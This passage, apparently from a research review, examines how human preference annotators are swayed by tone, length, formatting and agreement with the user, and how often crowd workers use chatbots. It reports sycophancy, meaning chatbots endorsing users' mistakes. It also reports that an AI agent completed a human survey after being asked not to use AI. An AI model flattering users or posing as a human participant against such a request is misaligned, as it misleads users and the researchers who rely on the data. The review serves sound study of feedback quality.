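In the second experiment, five models wrote 1,500 new answers, some without special instructions and others under one of four instructions: to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words, or to use technical language. Annotators saw the prompts and answers but not these instructions. One group marked errors, another scored quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate its true rate.

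The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals. The last column divides the annotators' rate by the researchers' rate.

| Hidden instruction | Annotators | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Even if every error that annotators marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in assertive ones. Whether an answer's language was simple or complex made little difference.

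Annotators marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. If annotators had caught the same share of errors in both, they would have marked fewer in the cautious answers too. The cautious tone may have prompted them to check more carefully, or it may have made them suspect errors in correct answers. The published totals can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show whether annotators and researchers marked the same answers. A developer would welcome more careful checking, but labels based on false suspicion would train a model not to express uncertainty even when it is justified.

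Annotators also missed more inconsistencies with the prompt when answers were assertive. They marked inconsistencies in 2.6% of assertive answers, 5.0% of ordinary ones and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers found them in 19.3%, 15.2% and 14.6%. Annotators had the prompt and needed no outside knowledge to spot these errors, so ignorance of the subject can't fully explain why they missed them.

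The researchers' method of combining marks also hid some errors. They generally took the majority view of four annotators and counted a tie as half an error. If each annotator independently caught 25% of errors, this method would catch only 16%, because the other annotators would usually outvote those who noticed an error.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers' own error rates come from small samples and correspond to 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The gap between the researchers' and annotators' rates was 22 points for assertive answers and 5 points for cautious ones. A rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a difference this large between the two gaps only about 3% of the time. Neither gap differs clearly from the 16-point gap for ordinary answers. The experiment is decent evidence that tone matters, but weak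 evidence on whether confident wording makes annotators miss errors, cautious wording helps them notice errors, or both.

Hosking and colleagues also did the expert ratings themselves, and they acknowledge that these were not strictly unbiased. They knew what they expected to find and could probably recognise an assertive answer, so they may have searched those answers harder for errors. Their expectations can't explain why the crowd annotators marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones.

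The hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious instructions raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues reached much the same conclusions with refusals included, but when they excluded refusals, the remaining cautious answers may have been to easier questions. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model wrote that it knew little about the subject, described ordinary gin instead, and wrongly claimed that distillation removes the alcohol. An annotator would have been right to mark that claim as an error, regardless of the answer's tone.

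A better-controlled experiment would add or remove a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. It would also need newer models, because those in this experiment, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, date from 2023. Current models probably make fewer errors, and the errors they do make are probably harder to spot.

### Attention checks and the halo effect

To check that annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. In the first experiment, annotators rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. Random clicking would do this about half the time, so at most about 6% of these judgments can have been random.

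Random clicking would not explain the missed errors either, because someone who ticks "yes" or "no" at random would mark errors in about half of all answers, rather than 2%. Annotators who always ticked "no" would miss many errors, but equally often in assertive and cautious answers.

However, an annotator can pass this check by skimming. Noticing a recipe in place of a news summary takes a moment, while verifying a date takes much longer. The instructions told annotators to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the pay suggests that few had time to do much of this. They received 60p for checking a pair of answers for errors, and the median annotator earned over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on each pair. This looks more like satisficing than random inattention. Annotators probably reported what they believed but judged accuracy by tone instead of searching, and because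 many of them used the same cue, they shared a bias.

Ratings of the mismatched answers also showed a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of separate qualities. A mismatched answer is irrelevant, but its facts should be no worse than usual, because the same model wrote it. Annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in mismatched answers. They did not mark more repetition, refusals or formatting errors, which are easier to see.

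Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided an answer was bad and then assumed it had other faults. Some may instead have misunderstood the question and marked an accurate recipe "incorrect" because it was not a summary of the news. If this halo effect is real, it could explain part of the result on tone, because cautious answers received the lowest quality scores and annotators may have expected errors in answers they already disliked. Separate ratings for correctness, coherence and helpfulness, like those NVIDIA collected, may also be less independent than they look.

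### Does confidence make an answer seem better?

Answers that one group rated as more assertive tended to receive higher quality scores from another group. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Assertiveness could therefore statistically account for 46% of the variation in quality scores and complexity for 28% (the squared correlations), though these shares overlap considerably.

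The correlations don't show that annotators reward confidence for its own sake. Good answers may sound more confident because the model knows the subject. The wording of the question also matters, because annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers tend to be more persuasive than bad ones.

Hosking and colleagues worried that RLHF might increase assertiveness faster than quality. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model when their answers had the same quality score. But the two models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Wen and colleagues later showed that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people with little time to check them, though they did not isolate the effect of tone.

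For more direct evidence on whether annotators choose confident answers, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, for expressions of certainty and uncertainty (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so annotators chose about 47% of the texts that contained one. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Annotators preferred plain statements to both, so they seem to have disliked doubt without liking confidence.

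Hedged texts may have lost for other reasons, since models may hedge when they have less to say. The effect is also small. A reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more heavily. On questions about capital cities, its scores averaged 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for replies expressing certainty and −1.86 for replies expressing uncertainty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain reply would beat an uncertain one 99.7% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues tested the model on fragments such as "I think it's", so its scores for full answers could be much closer.

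Newer reward models also penalize hedging. Every model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. This bias may not come entirely from human annotators, because many reward models learn partly from AI labels. AI judges also vary in how they treat hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in VLFeedback, a dataset of answers about images rated by GPT-4V, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length.

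### How people respond to hedges

People rely heavily on a reply's tone when they have nothing else to judge it by. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 Americans difficult trivia questions and only the opening words of a chatbot's reply. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time if it began confidently or plainly, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time if it began with a hedge. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people a similar task in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, and participants were more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. If a dataset has annotators in many countries, they may therefore penalise hedging to different degrees.

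Hedging can help people reject a model's errors if the model hedges the right statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task where people could accept or reject an AI's contributions. When the researchers hedged only the wrong contributions, acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which contributions to hedge, some correct ones were hedged, and acceptance of these fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences in this second test were not statistically significant, but their direction is consistent with people responding to hedges whether or not they are justified.

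In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged answers to factual questions with a reference answer beside them, and tone made almost no difference to their accuracy. They were 87.3% accurate on both plain answers and answers with expressions of certainty, and 87.0% accurate on answers with expressions of uncertainty. On the same task, GPT-4o marked 92.7% of one model's correct answers as correct when they were worded plainly, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. Each version had only three human judges and 100 answers, so the study could have missed an effect of a few points in people, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

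Annotators may judge by tone instead of checking the facts. Most annotators who compare chatbot answers have no reference answer to check against, and for many requests none exists.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 people, seems to contradict this. Participants judged 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot. Wrong advice lowered trust by two points on a seven-point scale, while whether the tone was confident or tentative made little difference. However, participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it was meant to sound tentative, so the survey hardly tested the effect of tone. It also did not vary tone and accuracy independently, and everyone saw the advice in the same order. For each of the five inaccurate answers, between 11% and 36% of participants still agreed that the advice was accurate.

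### Do experts miss fewer errors?

Experts should depend less on tone because they know more, but nobody seems to have tested this directly by having them rate confident and hedged versions of the same answers. The nearest evidence is *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), in which medical answers rephrased by GPT-5 and Claude scored close to the maximum for patients' trust, while experts rated none of the AI versions above the physicians' originals for accuracy, style or precision. This suggests that style influences experts less than it influences patients. But the study had few evaluators, and the rephrasing was meant to convey empathy rather than confidence.

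Experts miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. All the specialists had published on the subject and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Four in five of these claims had a planted error, so if any rejection of a false claim counted as correct, the experts missed between 24% and 49% of the planted errors.

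Evaluators with more expertise do not always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of training judged the same 70 chatbot answers to questions about medicines. The share of answers judged to contain factual errors was 46% at the beginner level, 33% at the advanced level and 56% at the expert level. The evaluators almost always agreed that physicians' answers were better, but agreed much less on which answers contained errors. Annotators can therefore give very similar preference labels even when they disagree considerably about the facts.

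Annotators also miss errors for reasons unrelated to tone. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labelled the summaries in the DeFacto dataset (*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, 2022). Other researchers later rechecked 500 summaries that these workers had labelled consistent with the source and found errors in 128 of them, with help from a language model that suggested possible errors (*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, 2025). One reason may be that people accept a summary if most of its sentences are accurate. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that human verdicts on whole summaries followed the average accuracy of the sentences, as judged by language models, more closely than the official rule that one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful.

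Giving annotators evidence can help. Huang and colleagues' experts reached 90.9% accuracy after four rounds of reviewing arguments and evidence from increasingly capable AI systems. Some of this gain may have come from experts deferring to an AI that happened to be right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

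## Length, formatting and agreement with the user in feedback datasets

Annotators can take in an answer's length, layout, confident wording and agreement with the user at a glance. In three public datasets, people chose the more verbose of two answers 58 to 68% of the time and the one with more structured formatting 62 to 75% of the time. Agreeing with the user helped in one dataset and mattered much less in the others. These are correlations, and longer answers often contain more, so the figures can't show whether annotators use length as a shortcut or like fuller answers.

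### Finding features without guessing them first

Researchers who study such preferences usually decide in advance which features of a response to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead used software to find the features. They applied it to seven datasets, including PRISM, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models.

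Suppose someone asks for help planning a weekend in Lisbon, and answer A is a bulleted list while answer B is two paragraphs. An OpenAI model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its content, and the researchers subtract B's numbers from A's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild such differences from 32 features, using about four per pair. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does. This stage does not use the annotators' choices.

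GPT-5 then names each feature. It reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the phrase better. If its marks do not correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers discard the feature. In a typical dataset, about 20 of the 32 features remained. The average correlation was 0.33, so the names are only approximate.

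Finally, the researchers test whether each feature predicts the label:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the formula includes ℓ, β describes how the feature relates to the label among answers of equal length.

Movva and colleagues report each result as the difference in answer A's win rate between pairs where A has the feature and pairs where B has it. A difference of +20 points therefore means that the answer with the feature wins about 60% of the time, not 70%.

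### What a dataset can measure

Annotators can express a preference only about something that differs between the two answers. If both answers to every question about marriage take a secular view, the labels cannot show whether annotators would have preferred a traditional one. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within pairs "measurable preferences" and those that predict the label "expressed preferences".

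The answers annotators choose between affect what a preference dataset measures. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and when someone asked about abortion, one model might discuss it while another declined. PRISM therefore mostly measures whether people want a chatbot to engage with such questions, and in what tone. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, so the dataset measures preferences between, for example, luxury and budget travel.

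A developer who found no preference about environmentalism in PRISM could not conclude that its annotators were indifferent to the topic. Developers don't need labels to find which features are measurable in a dataset, so they can check for gaps before paying annotators.

### How much a few features predict

The researchers used AUC to measure how well the features predict labels. AUC is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same labels scored 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing when that share is calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

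That average covers a wide range, from 30% for Anthropic's data to 77% for PRISM and 93% for Chatbot Arena. Some of the features, such as whether an answer refuses the request, matter a great deal to users, so the 93% does not mean that 93% of votes were shallow. The reward model itself scored only 0.716 on Chatbot Arena, which means both methods failed to predict many individual votes.

The method can also barely detect accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because the 1,536 numbers are unlikely to reflect whether an answer is right. If an annotator carefully checked facts, the results would barely show it.

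The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment's annotators had written for their choices. They used a language model to check whether each explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four strongest features. 60% did, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random. The features therefore correspond to things annotators talk about, but this is weaker evidence that the features caused the choices, because people can fluently justify choices they never made.

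### Opposite preferences and unsafe votes

Directness and structured formatting won in every dataset that Movva and colleagues examined closely, but many other preferences changed direction. Jokes helped an answer on Chatbot Arena and Reddit and hurt it in Anthropic's data. Chatbot Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while the strongest preference in PRISM was against one. Reddit's users favoured answers that took a critical stance, and Community Alignment's annotators did not. (The Reddit labels are upvotes on people's comments, so they come from neither paid annotators nor chatbots.)

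The datasets conflict more seriously over harmful requests. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset, so the refusal won only about 35% of the time. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. In the October 2025 version of their paper, which lists the features for all seven datasets, Movva and colleagues report that fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, but that fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines raised it by 10 points in the Tulu 3 mixture. Many developers combine these datasets and so train on contradictory labels.

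In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They also penalised answers by 14 points for avoiding sexual descriptions, even when the researchers excluded every pair containing an explicit refusal. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 most extreme refusal pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on a standard safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, without measurably harming its other abilities. Guessing would score 25% on that test.

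These unsafe votes are probably sincere. Chatbot Arena asks users which answer they prefer, and someone who asks for an erotic story does not want a refusal. In Coyne's terms, such a vote is a mistake if voters are extending the designers' judgment, but not if they are providing evidence of what users want. Paid annotators with safety guidelines might well choose the refusal, as Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to do even without detailed guidelines.

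An apparent preference can also result from which answers happened to be paired. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability put an answer at a 34-point disadvantage, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. Such examples suggest that annotators disliked the irrelevance of the advice, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

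### Formatting and concision in three datasets

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 40 traits, such as "is more concise". For each pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which one showed more of each trait, or that the trait did not distinguish them. The researchers then measured how often people had chosen the answer with more of the trait. They report this as a kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%, which the table converts back into the share of pairs that answer won.

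| Answer with more of this trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| Concise | 28% | 40% | 35% |
| Structured formatting | 75% | 62% | 73% |
| Agrees with the user | 52% | 66% | 56% |
| Agrees with the user even if wrong | 32% | 65% | 46% |

Structured formatting has a large effect on annotators' preferences in PRISM when the two responses differ in it, but they differed in only 20% of pairs, compared with 47% in MultiPref and 71% in Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on PRISM would therefore see this preference in a much smaller share of its training pairs.

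Gemini's marks for verbosity and formatting are fairly reliable. In a sample of 101 pairs, when both Gemini and two of the researchers saw a difference, their marks agreed 95% of the time for verbosity and 89% for formatting. They agreed only 64% of the time for factual correctness, so the last row of the table is less reliable.

The preference for formatting seems to be separate from any preference for length, although formatted answers tend to be long. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text gave an advantage of 19 points between answers of equal length, or a win rate of about 60%. Findeis and colleagues found a similar win rate, 62%, without holding length fixed.

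In Community Alignment, plain prose won only about 26% of the time against lists. Even if better models use more formatting, that can't explain this result, because a single model wrote all the answers.

Community Alignment's annotators generally preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Annotators differed more on this than on any other feature. When the researchers estimated a person's taste for lists from up to 16 of their conversations, predictions of that person's other choices improved by only about one percentage point of AUC. Random clicking would have produced no improvement, so some annotators apparently have a stable preference about layout.

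Developers who want votes have a reason to supply long, heavily formatted answers. In spring 2025, Meta had an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared its answers with those of the public release and found that the Arena version was more verbose and used more bold and italic text in at least 98% of comparisons.

### Length, in 2023 and now

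A mild preference for length can have a large effect on a trained model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to small models using three datasets. Only WebGPT had labels from human annotators, who chose between long answers to general questions. The labels in Stack came from upvotes on a technical forum, and software generated those in RLCD.

Training on WebGPT lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised the reward model's scores by 0.82 points. To measure how much of this gain did not come from length, the researchers sorted answers into groups of nearly equal length and compared scores before and after training within each group. Only 0.02 points of the gain, or 2%, remained. The remaining share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack.

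The estimate that 2% of the gain was unrelated to length is uncertain, because few answers from before and after training on WebGPT were similar in length. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, answers lengthened less and 15% of the gain was unrelated to length, though length still accounted for most of it.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favored longer answers, but length alone does not explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the answers that won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the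 original model discouraged repetition, so the model could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

The reward model had learned little from WebGPT besides length. It predicted 61.5% of labels correctly, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing may also have removed information about quality, since some longer answers presumably won because they were better.

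These models are small and old, and the finding does not carry over directly to current ones, but the human preference looks much the same. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer on average and that length alone could not separate them from rejected ones, which fits win rates of 58 to 68%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that RLHF greatly amplifies such a slight skew.

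Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the longer answer wins 58% of the time and nothing else distinguishes the two, the reward model scores it 0.32 higher. With the penalty λ = 0.1 from the earlier example about comforting answers, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.32/0.1), or about 25.

Reward models no longer all err in the same direction on length. *One Bias After Another* lengthened correct answers to mathematics questions without changing the result, and found that an older reward model rewarded the extra words while some of the best recent ones penalised them. The length of a chatbot's answers is therefore weak evidence about what its annotators liked.

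### Agreement with the user

Annotators may be partly responsible for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people or endorse their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71% of the labels it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

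Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred, but its effect was modest. With other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Annotators were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

That success contrasts with the 30% that Movva and colleagues' features achieved on Anthropic's data. The two studies used different subsets and measures, but the gap probably also arose because Movva and colleagues' software processed only the answers. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so their method could easily miss such agreement.

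Findeis and colleagues found that answers that agreed with a mistaken user won about 65% of the time on Chatbot Arena but only 32% in MultiPref. One difference is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, whereas MultiPref's annotators judged answers to other people's. People naturally think an answer that repeats their own false belief is correct, and they can spot such an error more easily in someone else's message.

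PRISM fits this explanation poorly. Its participants also wrote their own messages, yet mistaken agreement won only 46% of the time, which is not clearly different from half. The samples are also small, since Gemini marked a difference of this kind in 2% of MultiPref's pairs and 5% of those in the other two datasets. These labels also depend on Gemini's own judgment of what was false.

Annotators may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because they enjoy being agreed with, because they think a good assistant should be agreeable, or because they share the user's belief and think the answer is right, which doesn't involve flattery.

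### When length stands in for completeness

Longer answers differ from shorter ones in many ways, and any of these differences could be the reason annotators prefer them. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs and care only about completeness. They choose the more complete answer 75% of the time, and choose at random when two answers are equally complete.

| Which answer is more complete | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Win rate |
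|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 500 | 375 | 75% |
| Neither | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| The shorter one | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the two answers are equally complete. This suggests that they have no preference for length itself, and choose longer answers more often because those answers are more often complete.

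Now suppose that other annotators care only about length and choose the longer answer 60% of the time in every row, including the last, where the longer answer is less complete. Their overall rate is again 60%, so we can distinguish the two groups only by comparing their rates in each row.

In real data, someone has to judge completeness, and errors in that judgment can make length look important when it isn't. Suppose the longer answer is actually more complete in a quarter of the pairs marked "equally complete". If annotators care only about completeness, picking the more complete answer 75% of the time and splitting evenly when the answers are equally complete, the longer answer will still win 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 50%, or 56%, of these pairs.

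Adjusting for length can overcorrect. If annotators value complete answers and those answers need more words, holding length fixed removes part of a preference that developers would want to keep.

### Telling a shortcut from a taste

A preference for long or agreeable answers might come from a shortcut. A hurried annotator can see which answer is longer without reading either, and may assume it is more thorough. But annotators may also have read both answers and sincerely liked the fuller or friendlier one. A retest would not distinguish these explanations, because a shared shortcut and a sincere preference should both produce the same result again.

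By Findeis and colleagues' figures, MultiPref's expert annotators chose the more verbose answer about 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4 70%. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules. But the gap between experts and non-experts is only three points, which implies that such rules explain only a small part of the preference for verbose answers, or that experts use them nearly as much.

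An experiment could separate the effects of length and content by changing one at a time. The experimenter would write a short answer, a padded version that makes the same points in twice as many words, and a fuller version that is as long as the padded one but makes more points. Annotators who judge by length should prefer the padded version to the short one and have no preference between the padded and fuller versions. Those who value content should prefer the fuller version to the padded one and should not prefer the padded version to the short one.

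Some annotators might choose the padded answer because they sincerely enjoy a chattier style. Randomly assigned time limits would help identify them, because a taste for chattiness should not depend much on how long annotators have to choose. The experimenter could also highlight the sentences that add nothing and ask annotators to choose again, although some would switch just to please the experimenter.

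Formatting is easier to isolate, because the same words can appear with or without headings and bullets. To test for agreement, the experimenter would keep both answers fixed and change only the opinion that the user expresses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar test for AI models, which evaluate the same text after a user claims to like or dislike it. With human annotators, the experimenter should also ask for their own opinions beforehand, to distinguish those who favor whichever answer agrees with the user from those who favor the answer they think is true, regardless of the user's opinion.

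Existing votes are a poor substitute for such an experiment. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set of Chatbot Arena votes in which the longer or more heavily formatted answer lost. A reward model that has only learned to favour length will do badly on it. But nobody assigned the lengths at random, so we can't tell from the test why voters preferred the shorter answer in those pairs, or the longer one in the rest.

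## Annotators who let a language model do the work

Annotators who can't tell which of two long answers is better, or don't want to spend time finding out, can ask a chatbot. Studies have estimated that between 8% and 84% of crowd workers use a language model for written tasks, depending mainly on the platform. Nobody appears to have measured how often annotators use one for preference labels. Labels copied from a chatbot would be hard to notice, because they can raise agreement between annotators.

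### Summaries of medical papers

The first estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

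They trained a small language model to tell machine-written summaries from human ones. The human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study, before chatbots could do the job. ChatGPT produced the 320 machine examples from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

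The classifier estimated the probability that a model had written each of the 46 new summaries. The estimate was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%), hence the widely quoted range of 33 to 46%. With so few summaries, the true share written by a model could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, but used them only to check the classifier afterwards. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but this alone proves little because many had pasted passages from the abstract. At the stricter cut-off, the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full. This is a weak test, because a classifier that flagged 15 of the 46 at random would also have flagged none of those five 12% of the time. The researchers' classifier also flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract,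 which is more convincing because the pasted text must have come from somewhere else.

A month later, the researchers worked with colleagues from Prolific and Microsoft to repeat the task on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they estimated that 33 to 35% of 168 workers had used a model. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task, which combined technical hurdles with requests not to use a model. The table shows four of them. "Strong signs" means a worker finished implausibly fast or pasted in text from ChatGPT's interface.

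| Version of the task | Classifier's estimate | Admitted using ChatGPT | Strong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request or hurdle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct request, abstract shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct request, pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut the classifier's estimate of model use by a little over 40%. The request alone reduced the estimate only slightly, but far fewer people admitted using ChatGPT, so some workers were probably hiding it. Across all nine versions, only 11 of the 31 workers with strong signs of model use admitted it.

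These hurdles are weaker now. Chatbots can read a screenshot, so showing the text as an image no longer prevents anyone from using one.

### The same survey on two platforms

Summarising is a task unusually well suited to chatbots. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open questions. In July and August 2025, they gave it to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States and with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged 4 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

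They flagged anyone who did at least one of the following:

- copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere
- pasted text at least once for every open question
- pasted a phrase from a chatbot's interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT"
- said at the end that they had used a model

Xu and Malkin could not know who had used a model. They devised these rules by inspecting the same responses they later classified, so the rules partly reflect their suspicions. The rules would misclassify someone who pastes in answers written in a separate editor as a model user, and would miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

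Such errors cannot easily explain so large a gap between the platforms. The gap does not depend on the confessions either, since copying and pasting alone would have flagged 39 of the 49 people on Mechanical Turk. But 20 of the 49 had closely related internet addresses, so a few people or groups may have been running many accounts. In that case, the 83.7% describes the share of responses better than the share of people.

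On Prolific, the researchers also flagged 1 of 50 people who took a longer survey and none of the 50 people they had asked not to use AI. Neither rate differs significantly from the original 8%.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate from three studies of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. The researchers looked for people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers, then checked each suspicious answer by hand against the keystrokes. About 9% of participants had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them.

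Estimates of model use on Prolific fell from 30% in 2023 to under 10% in 2025, but differences between the studies may explain the drop. The later tasks were less suited to a chatbot, and the later studies counted pasted text instead of using a classifier.

### People with chatbots and automated agents

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, measured how often software completes a whole survey by itself. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 sources looked automated, compared with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. A person who reads the questions and pastes in ChatGPT's answers would not count, so the result is compatible with the higher figure of 8 to 9% on Prolific. The researchers also found signs of people using models to improve their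 answers, especially to open or difficult questions.

Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and the lead author, Andrew Gordon, works there. In testing, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents can pass as survey participants, declined to collaborate. He told Retraction Watch that outsiders could not verify the findings because Prolific had not given them access to the detector.

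Chatbots probably did not produce even the flagged responses on Mechanical Turk. Those responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, as one would expect from older form-filling scripts. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

AI agents could eventually affect preference labels more than pasted text does, because they can click on answers. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents to complete their survey, 90 times each. Gemini's agent always refused, Claude's finished 35 times and Perplexity's finished 28 times. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's agent refused every time, but Perplexity's still finished 7 of 30 attempts.

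### Reports from Scale AI and OpenAI projects

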